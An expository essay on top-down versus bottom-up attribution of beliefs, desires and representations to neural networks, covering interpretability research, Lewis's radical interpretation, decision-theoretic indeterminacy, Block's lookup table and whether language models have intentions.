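# Top-down and bottom-up attribution of content to the internals of neural networks

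## What it means to say that part of a network represents something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small calculations, which training adjusts. Language models are large neural networks. People who study networks sometimes say that part of a network represents something, for instance that one pattern of activity stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. They also say that a whole network believes, wants or intends something, such as to win a game of chess. Both kinds of claim attribute content, which is what a state represents or is about.

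Long before language models existed, philosophers disagreed about where to begin when attributing content to people and animals. Top-down ascription begins with the whole system and attributes the beliefs and desires that make sense of what it does. The system's parts get their content, if they have any, from their role in the whole. Bottom-up assignment begins with individual internal units, gives each a content, and builds the system's beliefs and goals from them.

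### A layer of three neurons

Suppose a network takes two inputs, the brightness of the left half of a picture and the brightness of the right half, each a number between 0 and 1. Both inputs go to each of three neurons. A neuron is a short calculation. It multiplies each input by a fixed number (a weight), adds up the results and one more fixed number (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

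| Neuron | Weight on left | Weight on right | Bias | Activation, left 0.9 and right 0.3 | Activation, left 0.3 and right 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The three neurons form a layer, and their activations, listed in order, form a vector a, which is (0.6, 0, 0.2) for the picture with the bright left half. In symbols, a = σ(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the table of weights, b the biases and σ the activation function. A deep network repeats this step, using the vector a from one layer as the input x of the next. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

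Three activations are also the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space, and a direction is a line through that space. The activity along a direction is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of the direction. Along (1, −1, 0), the two pictures give 0.6 and −0.6, which is how much brighter the left half is than the right. No single neuron gives that number, because neuron 1 is zero whenever the right half is brighter and neuron 2 is zero whenever the left half is. The same two neurons also determine the activity along (1, 1, 0), which is 0.6 for both pictures and measures the contrast between the halves regardless of which is brighter.

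Layers in large models have thousands of neurons, and many researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of neuron activations. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), a paper on models that control robots, gives the example of "fast". Researchers who find the direction for this concept can track when and how the model uses it. A layer may have more of these directions than neurons if the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

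### Vehicles and contents

A single neuron added in the next layer sums the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts 0.3, so it is active when the two halves of the picture differ enough. One would naturally say that the direction (1, 1, 0) represents an edge down the middle of the picture. The direction is then the vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries a content, and the edge is the content.

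The word "feature" blurs this distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use it sometimes for a component of the model and sometimes for a property of the input. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both uses in one well-known 2020 paper on image classifiers. In that paper, weights connect features, which places features inside the network, but neurons also recognise features such as dogs' heads, which places them in the world. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the property that a direction or unit responds to. One can then ask what a model represents separately from where and how it does so, and these questions may need different methods.

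Identifying what a part of a network represents is difficult. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture, because its activity correlates with all three. The direction in the toy network also correlates with several things it could represent.

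Machine learning mostly uses the verb "represent" loosely. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a paper on the geometry of activations, calls the whole vector of hidden activations the network's internal representation of its input, without requiring it to pass any further test. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept this usage in engineering but object to drawing conclusions from it about what models really represent. Those conclusions need an account of what determines a state's content, which the loose usage doesn't provide.

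Baker and colleagues sort uses of the word "represents" by how much they require. The most permissive use says that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This use does not allow for misrepresentation, because a statistical dependence cannot be mistaken. A stricter use requires that the information bear on the system's goals or come in a format that later stages could readily use. The strictest requires that later stages actually use the information.

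The first layer of the toy network carries perfect information about which half is brighter, along the direction (1, −1, 0), but nothing downstream uses it. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations, would recover this information without error. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to internal activity, shows that the information is unused, because swapping the activations of neurons 1 and 2 leaves the output exactly the same. Hardly anyone denies that networks represent things in the permissive sense. The dispute between top-down and bottom-up accounts is about the demanding sense.

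### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Unlike a concept, such as that of an edge or a bridge, a proposition is true or false. One example is the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief, desire or intention, directed at a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers consider belief a propositional attitude.

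In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) imagines a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of active concepts would be the same for both, except perhaps for a negation, and it would leave out how the concepts combine. Knowing the proposition still leaves open the system's attitude toward it. A system might represent that lenders often turn down a certain group of people because it takes this to be true, because it aims to bring it about, or because it is supposing it for the sake of an inference.

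Chalmers defines interpretability as explaining what AI systems do in terms that humans can understand. He divides it into behavioural interpretability, which studies inputs and outputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals. Mechanistic research may try to identify the procedure a network runs (algorithmic interpretability) or what its internal states stand for (representational interpretability). *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) had already made much the same distinction, between "algorithmic" and "semantic" interpretation. Chalmers further divides representational interpretability into conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, and propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes.

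Some findings do not show representation even at the conceptual level. For example, one unit extracted from a language model is active when the model flatters its user. A person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery or even having the concept, so the unit may mark a trait of the model without representing flattery.

Attitudes can also be occurrent or dispositional. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, the belief may be active in her mind, which makes it occurrent. The rest of the time she still has the belief, but it is inactive, or dispositional. Chalmers applies the distinction to networks by placing occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. If he is right, a method that reads only activations will miss any attitude that the current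 input has not activated. Anyone who believes p also arguably believes "p or q" for every q, which makes infinitely many dispositional beliefs, and a finite network can't have a separate place for each. A bottom-up account therefore has to identify a limited set of basic beliefs and let the others follow from them.

None of this requires networks to have minds. Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat has, such as representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming for 70. Anyone who objects to "belief" and "desire" can substitute "model" and "goal".

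### Where to begin

Suppose a chess program wins by moving its queen to f8. Chalmers uses a move like this to illustrate thought logging, his term for a running record of a system's attitudes. The log might list a goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then a goal of making that move. Either top-down or bottom-up attribution could produce these entries.

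Working top-down, one asks which beliefs and goals would together make the program's moves reasonable, in this game and in the others it would play. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, put the general problem in terms of a man called Karl. Given all the facts about Karl as a physical system, we must "solve for the rest": what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The attraction of this approach is that it assumes nothing about how the system is organised internally. As Stalnaker (2004) explains in *Lewis on Intentionality*, one asks what a state with a given content would lead the system to do, rather than first picking out a candidate representation and then asking what it means. The ascription of a belief could therefore be correct even if the machinery behind it were scattered across many components, none of which represented anything on its own.

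The bottom-up procedure looks inside the program for units that stand for the queen, for the square f8 and for winning. It then looks for how the program combines them into a proposition, and for what makes that proposition a goal or a judgement. *Reduction of Mind*, which Lewis published twenty years after the Karl paper, describes a pure version of this approach and attributes it to an invented opponent, Strawman. Strawman holds that people think in an inner language. Causal links tie one of its words to the property of being French and another to a man named André. Together the two words form a sentence that is true if André is French, and to believe that he is French is to have that sentence stored in the right way. Lewis thought this was wrong, but it has strengths. On this view, a modest vocabulary yields an enormous range of thoughts, each belief has a definite location and definite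 effects, and an investigator could in principle read off a belief that has never shown in the system's behaviour.

### Finding out, and making it so

People often confuse the question of how we find out what a state represents with the question of what makes it represent that thing. Lewis used an interpreter who knows every physical fact about Karl as a dramatic device, but the problem he meant to pose was "how do the facts determine these facts?" Chalmers draws the same distinction with the plus sign. Saying that "+" means addition is different from saying that it does so because of the way a community uses it.

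We can learn what the parts of a network represent by examining them one at a time, even if each part has its content only because of its role in the whole system. A child learns what "+" means from a chart of symbols, one symbol at a time, although the sign has that meaning only because of its place in a whole practice of calculating. Likewise, a researcher might train a probe on one direction in a language model and learn from it that the model takes the Eiffel Tower to be in Paris. A top-down theorist can accept this result and still hold that the direction has its content because of its part in a system whose behavior as a whole makes sense on that reading. On this view, the probe is a convenient way of detecting the content.

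The reverse combination is also possible. Williams and colleagues point out that behaviour helps researchers find mechanisms by showing what needs explaining and by ruling out hypotheses. A researcher could use behaviour in this way and still hold that a unit represents cats because of a causal link between that unit and cats. So a successful probe does not refute the top-down account of what content is. Likewise, a failed search for parts that match single beliefs does not show that a system has no beliefs, unless one already assumes that beliefs need such parts.

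Philosophers differ on which facts an interpreter may use. On Chalmers's reading, Donald Davidson, who launched radical interpretation in 1973, restricted the interpreter to behaviour. Lewis allowed every physical fact, including the history of the person being interpreted and the state of all their inner parts. For AI systems, Chalmers adds computational interpretation, which starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, as well as relevant facts about its surroundings.

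A top-down approach can use data about internals as well as behaviour. Lewis's procedure starts from Karl as a whole person, even though his data cover every particle in Karl's head. Lewis said that solving for Karl was not a real-life task. Doing the same for a network is much closer to one, because the people who run it can record nearly every number in it.

### Pages and maps

Here, an internal state is unstructured if it has no separable parts that each carry just one of its contents. Lewis's example is a piece of paper that represents Collingwood as east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne). If the paper is a page of sentences, one may be able to tear out a strip with only that information. If it is a map, any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show other things, such as the street along their border.

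An "unstructured" representation can still have many parts. A map does, but its parts do not match up one to one with the propositions that are true according to it. Stalnaker observes that a single map-like structure in someone's head would still determine many propositions that the person believes, and that what is going on in the head is different from what the person believes. Chalmers does not require a particular format either. He counts a mouse's map-like representation of places as a generalized attitude, and suggests that its content could be stated as a spatial layout or as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the complete ways things could be that fit the map.

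## Working out beliefs and desires from behaviour

Top-down ascription is a bit like solving a set of equations. The interpreter knows what the system does and, in some versions of the method, its history, surroundings and internal workings. The unknowns are the system's beliefs and desires and, if it speaks, the meanings of its words. The constraints linking what is known to what is unknown are mostly versions of the assumption that the system is fairly rational and not too badly wrong about the world. Some philosophers also accept interpretationism, the view that to have a belief or desire is to be a system whose best overall interpretation includes it.

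### From translating words to interpreting people

The procedure began as a puzzle about translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language and has no bilingual to help. The linguist can observe only what is happening around the speakers and which sentences they accept or reject. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits the same occasions, because nobody sees one without the other. Asking the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help, since the linguist has to translate "same" too and can adjust that translation to fit either hypothesis. Quine called this the indeterminacy of translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*,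 the moral is that there is never one uniquely correct way of determining what other people mean and believe.

Quine's linguist matches the expressions of one language with those of another. According to *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, Davidson's interpreter goes further and tries to make the speakers themselves intelligible. This is difficult because what speakers say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean. If someone says "Es regnet" in bright sunshine, they may be wrong about the weather, or the sentence may not mean that it is raining. Davidson addressed this with the principle of charity, under which the interpreter should assign meanings that make most of the sentences the speaker holds true in fact true.

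This assumes that the interpreter already knows which sentences the speaker holds true, and Davidson later proposed a way to find out. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the steps in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. The interpreter offers the speaker pairs of sentences and observes which of the two the speaker would rather have true, without knowing what either means. From the pattern of choices, the interpreter works out which expression functions as "not both", and can then use it to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter then uses decision theory to separate how likely the speaker thinks each sentence is from how much the speaker wants it to be true, and applies the principle of charity only after that.

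Daniel Dennett's version applies even to systems without language. To take the intentional stance toward something is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and senses, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. People predict a chess program's moves this way because tracing its electronics would be infeasible. For Dennett, a system that we can predict reliably and in detail this way has the beliefs we attribute to it.

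The philosopher Robert Williams objects that if this were an account of what beliefs are, each person's beliefs would depend on some interpreter's projects and beliefs, which would depend on a further interpreter's, and so on. He concludes that Dennett was describing only how people attribute attitudes, not what attitudes are. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* rejects that reading of Dennett, who also held that useful attributions are true and that the patterns they pick out are real. A pattern can exist in a chess program's moves even if only someone who wants to beat the program would bother to look for it. But the paper takes the objection seriously, because a correct interpretation of a lion should reflect the lion's interests, not the human interpreter's.

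### Solving for Karl

Lewis's interpreter starts with all the physical facts about Karl and has to work out three things: Karl's beliefs and desires as we would describe them, the same attitudes as Karl would express them, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. Six principles constrain the answers, and most of the constraint comes from two of them.

The rationalization principle requires that the beliefs and desires attributed to Karl give him good reasons for his behaviour. "Behaviour" here means bodily movement. The movement of Karl's fingers along certain paths counts, but signing a cheque does not, because that description already includes his intentions. In decision theory terms, whatever Karl does should have at least as much expected utility as anything else he could have done. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by the probability Karl gives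 each one.

Under Lewis's principle of charity, we should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have had given his evidence, so he need not agree with us. The same method of learning from experience should therefore lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. Similarly, the same basic values should yield our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. Lewis wanted only an approximate fit, because upbringing can change the method and the values themselves. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

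The other four principles concern language:

- Truthfulness: if one of Karl's words means that a lion is present, he should want to avoid uttering it when there is no lion, and should believe there is one when he hears others utter it.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules should yield the meanings of all his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
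- Triangle: his attitudes should come out the same whether he expresses them or we do.

Lewis preferred to work out a person's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as just more behaviour, and to work out the meanings of their words afterwards. He thought Davidson's sentence-based approach paid too little attention to beliefs that show in what people do rather than in what they say. Lewis's first step works just as well for a creature that can't speak.

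### How Lewis differs from a behaviourist

Lewis argued in *Reduction of Mind* that beliefs and desires have to satisfy such principles because the words "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from folk psychology, the largely unspoken theory that people use to understand each other. According to that theory, a system of beliefs and desires tends to cause behaviour that serves the desires if the beliefs are true, and perception constantly updates the beliefs. Anything that departs too far from this pattern doesn't deserve the name. Lewis called this constitutive rationality, because being somewhat rational is part of what it is to have these attitudes.

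The word "somewhat" matters. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* shows that Lewis never took the correct interpretation to be the one that makes an agent as rational as possible, though many critics have read him that way. Ordinary people know that others overlook things and reason badly, so folk psychology predicts mistakes. An interpretation that explained every blunder as a clever plan would fit folk psychology worse than one that treated some of them as mistakes.

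A behaviourist could accept all of this, because on a behaviourist analysis a person's beliefs and desires are the ones that best make sense of how that person is disposed to behave. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour, so he applied the same standard to those states. He assigned to an inner state, presumably a pattern of neural activity, the beliefs and desires that best make sense of the behaviour it *typically* causes.

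A state's typical behaviour is the behaviour it causes in members of the same kind, such as human beings. Someone who is completely paralysed does nothing, so a behaviourist has very little to explain. But she may be in the same state that causes other people to fetch a glass of water, in which case, on Lewis's account, she wants some water. His 1974 paper had not made this clear, and in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had posed the problem too individualistically. Karl might believe himself a fool and desire fame, even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would include neither attitude, because he is in states that play the roles of that belief and that desire in other people.

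Lewis assigned content to the whole inner state, and left open whether it divides into smaller pieces with contents of their own. Elliott explains the idea with a comparison that Lewis drew in a letter to Stalnaker. We label temperatures with numbers because the relations among the numbers match the relations among the temperatures, but a room at 70 degrees doesn't contain the number 70. A proposition likewise labels a state's place in a network of causes and effects, and the state doesn't need to contain anything that looks like the proposition.

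### Ann, Ben and Cara

A small example shows why the constraints may not be strong enough to single out one interpretation. Suppose an agent can take an umbrella or leave it. Let p be the agent's credence in rain (how likely the agent thinks rain is, from 0 to 1), d the value of staying dry if it rains, and c the burden of carrying the umbrella. An agent that takes the umbrella bears the burden c whatever the weather and gains d only if it rains, so it takes the umbrella when p·d > c.

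Ann thinks that rain is very likely and mildly dislikes getting wet (p = 0.9, d = 2). Ben thinks that rain is unlikely but hates getting wet (p = 0.3, d = 5). For both of them, c = 1. Since p × d is 1.8 for Ann and 1.5 for Ben, both more than c, they both take an umbrella. An interpreter who sees Karl take his umbrella can't tell whether he is like Ann or Ben.

One could give Karl a heavier umbrella. At a burden of 1.6, Ann still takes it and Ben leaves it at home. But this test measures only the product of p and d. If Ben disliked getting wet slightly more, with d = 6, his product would also be 1.8, and he and Ann would make the same choice for every umbrella.

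A better test is to offer Karl a prize and let him choose whether he wins it if it rains or if it stays dry. Ann bets on rain, while Ben bets on dry weather whatever his d. The interpreter can then offer Karl a choice between the bet on rain and lottery tickets with known chances of winning the same prize. If Karl is indifferent between the bet and a ticket with a 0.9 chance, his credence in rain is 0.9. If he also stops taking umbrellas at a burden of 1.8, then d is 1.8/0.9 = 2.

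Ann and Ben also act differently after new evidence. Suppose they see a barometer reading that they both know is three times as common before dry weather as before rain. Ann's credence in rain falls from 0.9 to 0.75, so p·d is 1.5. This still exceeds the umbrella's burden of 1, so she takes it. Ben's credence falls from 0.3 to 0.125, so his p·d is now at most 0.75 and he leaves the umbrella behind.

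All these tests assume that the weather doesn't change how much things matter. Cara, like Ben, has a credence of 0.3 in rain. But compared with Ann, she cares three times as much about everything that happens in the rain and a seventh as much about everything that happens in dry weather. Staying dry in the rain is worth 6 to her, and carrying the umbrella is worth −3 in the rain and −1/7 in dry weather.

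| | Ann | Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Net gain from the umbrella if it rains | 2 − 1 = 1 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Gain × credence in rain | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Loss from the umbrella if it stays dry | 1 | 1/7 |
| Loss × credence in dry weather | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Cara will also bet on rain, although she thinks it unlikely, because a prize won in the rain is worth 21 times as much to her as the same prize won on a dry day. Her response to the barometer doesn't distinguish her from Ann either. After the reading, the expected gain from the umbrella is three times the expected loss for both of them, so both take it. In general, if we replace a credence p with any other credence q strictly between 0 and 1, and multiply every value in the rain by p/q and every value in dry weather by (1 − p)/(1 − q), the expected utility of every action stays the same.

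To tell Ann from Cara, an interpreter has to assume that the prize and the burden are worth the same in either weather. The tests also assume that the agent understands the bet. Davidson rejected this method, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey had devised, because the interpreter would have to describe the bets in a language the agent already understood. The offer must also leave the agent's attitudes unchanged. Elliott points out that expected utility theory connects people's choices in a situation only with their beliefs and desires in that situation, which might differ if they had other options. For example, if someone offers Karl generous odds on rain, he may wonder what they know.

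### Do the facts settle the answer?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that examples like this defeat the attempt to use decision theory to derive beliefs and desires from physical facts. Lewis and Davidson both admired Ethan Bolker's theorem about Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the theorem yields probabilities and utilities that account for all of them. But unless there is no limit to how good things can get for the agent, several sets of probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences, because the preferences fix only products of the two. The sets can even differ on which of two events the agent thinks more likely. Suppose Karla, their version of Karl, is sure that snow is likelier in Copenhagen than in London. If snow in each city is combined with something she wants, such as a successful career, her preferences don't settle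 which combination she considers more probable.

Economists and philosophers have ways to obtain unique probabilities, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reject each of them as a basis for interpretation. The statistician Leonard Savage assumed that agents have preferences about "constant acts", which would bring about the same consequence however the world turned out. This extends to everything the assumption that the prize is equally good in all weathers. But no real act would have the same consequence whether or not a meteorite wiped out humanity, and an agent who knows this may have no preferences about constant acts. Another approach takes as given which things an agent finds more likely, but this is part of what the interpreter was supposed to work out.

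Elliott replies that Lewis never needed preferences alone to settle what people believe, because an interpretation must also fit how the agent's attitudes would change with different evidence. Part of Karl's fear of clowns, for example, is that he would run away if he saw one, even if he never does see one. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter can't use Karl's evidence without already knowing how he interprets it and what he believed beforehand. Elliott answers that the interpreter works out experiences, beliefs, desires and options together, so none of them has to be known first.

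This answer seems right about circularity, but it doesn't rule out Cara, who responds to evidence exactly as Ann does. Lewis expected fit with evidence and behaviour to leave content badly underdetermined, so he added what he called principles of humanity, which favour attitudes we can recognise as reasonable. A basic craving for a saucer of mud, for instance, would be unintelligible. Caring 21 times as much about everything whenever it rains looks equally strange, which is a reason to think Karl is like Ann. We need these principles to decide between Ann and Cara, but Lewis only sketched them, so they are the least developed part of the theory. They are also the part that depends most on what human beings happen to find reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three people with different values would interpret Karla charitably in three different ways.

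Some indeterminacy is harmless. Multiplying all of Ann's values by ten changes nothing about her, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes nothing about the weather. Davidson thought that all differences between equally good interpretations were of this kind. But Ann and Cara differ in more than scale, because one expects rain and the other doesn't. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy where no interpretation satisfies every constraint, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two perfect solutions could assign different beliefs and desires. If someone proved that the known constraints permitted this, he wrote, it would show only "that we have not yet found all the constraints."

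### Natural properties

The best-known constraint that Lewis added came from a debate about language. Hilary Putnam had argued that unless something restricts what a theory's words refer to, the theory will come out true as long as it is consistent and the world contains enough things. For example, even if some emeralds are not green, we can make "All emeralds are green" true by letting "green" refer to some odd collection that contains every emerald, and reinterpreting the theory's other words in similar ways.

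Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others. Green things resemble each other. A property like "grue", which belongs to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then, groups together things that don't. An interpretation is admissible only if it assigns fairly natural properties to the predicates. The best admissible interpretation may then make some of the theory false, as should be possible. Putnam answered that we can reinterpret the word "natural" as we like too. According to Lewis, this misunderstands the constraint, which requires an interpretation to assign properties that *are* natural, not just to make the sentence "these properties are natural" true.

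Stalnaker finds that reply wholly convincing, but doubts that the constraint helps when the thing to interpret is behaviour. The constraint limits what each predicate of a language can stand for, and a pattern of behaviour has no predicates. Lewis can't simply supply some, because he wanted to explain thought without assuming an inner language. Stalnaker tries to rescue the idea by allowing an agent to have only those total states of belief that could be expressed by some theory whose predicates stand for natural properties. He concludes that this is too weak, because we can make almost any beliefs fit the agent's behaviour by adjusting its desires, without using a single gruesome property.

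The case of Ann and Ben supports him. Both think about rain and umbrellas, and a credence of 0.3 in rain is no less natural than one of 0.9, a point that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make about probabilities in general. An interpreter can appeal to naturalness to rule out that Karl believes emeralds are grue, but not to decide how likely he thinks rain is. Elliott regards naturalness as only one of the principles of humanity, and not an essential one. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* reports a further objection, that much of what people think about is not natural in Lewis's sense. For example, the sea contains far more besides H2O than a cup of tea does, yet we count the sea as water but not the tea, apparently because of our interests.

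Stalnaker's remedy is to let causes help determine content. If perceptual beliefs are partly about whatever normally produces them, an interpreter can use Karl's surroundings as well as his movements to decide what he believes. But then two people with identical brains in different surroundings might have different beliefs, which Lewis wanted to avoid at the most basic level of content.

The 2026 conference paper *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies the old problem to AI agents and challenges Chalmers's proposal for thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint equally well, there may be no single correct log, and the entries will partly reflect the interpreter's choices. This would matter in practice because whether an agent is trustworthy seems to depend on what it believes and wants. The paper concludes that we must either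 give up interpretationism or find strict constraints, such as ideal rationality, that single out one interpretation.

The worry is real, but ideal rationality would not solve it, since Ann and Cara both maximise expected utility perfectly. The principles that favour Ann concern which desires make sense, and they are less reliable for an AI agent than for a neighbour because we have less reason to expect its basic desires to resemble ours. The network's weights and activations, which Chalmers would let the interpreter use, could help choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well if some principle connected them with content. However, different interpretations of the internals can also fit equally well.

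### Block's lookup table

The problem so far has been that one pattern of behaviour supports too many interpretations. The philosopher Ned Block raised a different problem, that a system might behave exactly like a thinking being and have no thoughts. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it.

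Block's target is a descendant of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block points out that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father" and returning stock questions, was so engaging that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Block therefore improves the definition by dropping the judge. A system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to reply sensibly to any sequence of messages, including those nobody actually sends.

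The usual objections to behaviourism don't refute the claim that this disposition is sufficient for intelligence. A paralysed person can think without behaving accordingly, which shows only that the disposition isn't necessary. A perfect actor can pretend to be in pain, but a system that could pretend to be intelligent in every possible conversation would, it seems, have to be intelligent.

Block's counterexample is a machine that replies by consulting a list, prepared by programmers, of every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are always sensible. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the reply that comes next. It never draws an inference. It satisfies the improved definition, at least for an hour, but Block denies that it is intelligent, since the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list. Nobody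 could build such a machine, because even a single message of 100 characters, using 30 different symbols, can take more than 10^147 forms, and the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, because his claim is about what intelligence is.

Block also denies that his view is prejudice against unfamiliar minds. If we met Martians who behaved as we do and then discovered that their minds used quite different mechanisms, he thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. He accepts that thinking can involve different kinds of processing, but he does not count looking up answers as one of them.

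A defender of behaviour can argue that Block's machine lacks intelligence for some reason other than its processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism* attributes the lack to the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour. If so, the example doesn't refute behaviourism. A bolder response is to accept that the machine has a mind. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that only the relations between a brain's inputs and outputs matter for cognition, however the two are connected. His version of Block's machine is a computer that runs an enormous set of spreadsheets and controls a human body by radio. Each sheet lists every possible pattern of sensory signals, along with the muscle response to each and the number of the sheet to open next. The body behaves, and is disposed to behave, exactly as it would have with its original brain. Pelczar's view implies that the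 spreadsheets believe whatever that brain would have believed.

Lewis may not escape Block's argument, even though he assigned content to inner states and not to behaviour. Which spreadsheet is open depends on everything the body has sensed so far, and determines how the body would respond to whatever comes next. That is very close to the role Lewis gave to a whole system of beliefs and desires, and Pelczar counts him among those who think the wiring doesn't matter. A follower of Lewis could deny that the spreadsheets have beliefs by adding a requirement about how the inner state works, for example that one stored item must contribute to many different responses. But then ascribing beliefs would depend on the system's parts, which Lewis's method was meant to leave open.

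No real system could contain Block's table, so sensible behaviour across a huge range of new situations is still strong evidence that a system does more than look up answers. Passing a short test is much weaker evidence, because a small table or a few keyword tricks could be enough to pass it.

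## Ascribing beliefs and desires to language models

Suppose we tell a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu. It replies that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could explain this reply by the model's training text and the weights that resulted from it. We could also explain it by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such professors. Lederman and Mahowald use this example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* to show how an interpretationist would approach a language model.

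They judge explanations by three standards: how accurate the predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second standard, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. Saying that a woman buys coffee because she wants some does much better, because we can predict without doing any physics that she will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow.

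Attributing beliefs to a chatbot can help explain its answers even when some of them are wrong. If the chatbot makes up the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it still helps us predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would no longer explain them. If this happened on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that the chatbot had no beliefs.

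### Marion Starlight

In their main argument, Lederman and Mahowald use names to challenge the view that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, the models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, that pass on what people have written. A model's words must then get their meaning from human text, just as the word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because a causal chain leads back to someone who wrote about him.

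New sentences can also get their meaning from human sentences. If a program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because its words and structure come from human sentences. If a program that picked words at random happened to produce the same sentence, the sentence would be more like sand that the wind had blown into the shape of letters.

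Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him in the training text. In another version of the task, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names the picture's parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

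Perhaps the names get their meaning from the intentions of people other than the writers of the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups. The first is the human raters who help train chatbots, but models trained without raters can probably produce such names too. The second is the model's builders, who may have intended its words to have meaning. But another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful names. The third is the user, who may intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a random word generator could have produced the same prompt by chance. The fourth and most promising group is readers, but letting readers supply the meaning seems to count too much as meaningful. If frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rained, people could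 learn about the weather from them, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

If the model has intentions, it can introduce a name the way people do, so there is no puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these cases are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) also think that meaning requires certain intentions, but they find it implausible that models have them and conclude that the outputs mean nothing.

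Which argument is better depends on whether we are more certain that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre or that models lack intentions. The name certainly seems to refer to him, but the surrounding description would lead readers to Robespierre even if the name meant nothing, and the model could have borrowed the meanings of the ordinary words in that description. The example is therefore fairly weak evidence for intentions.

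### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue for a much stronger conclusion without relying on any theory of what beliefs are. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then add a series of links between mental capacities:

- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about it.
- Anything that knows something believes it.
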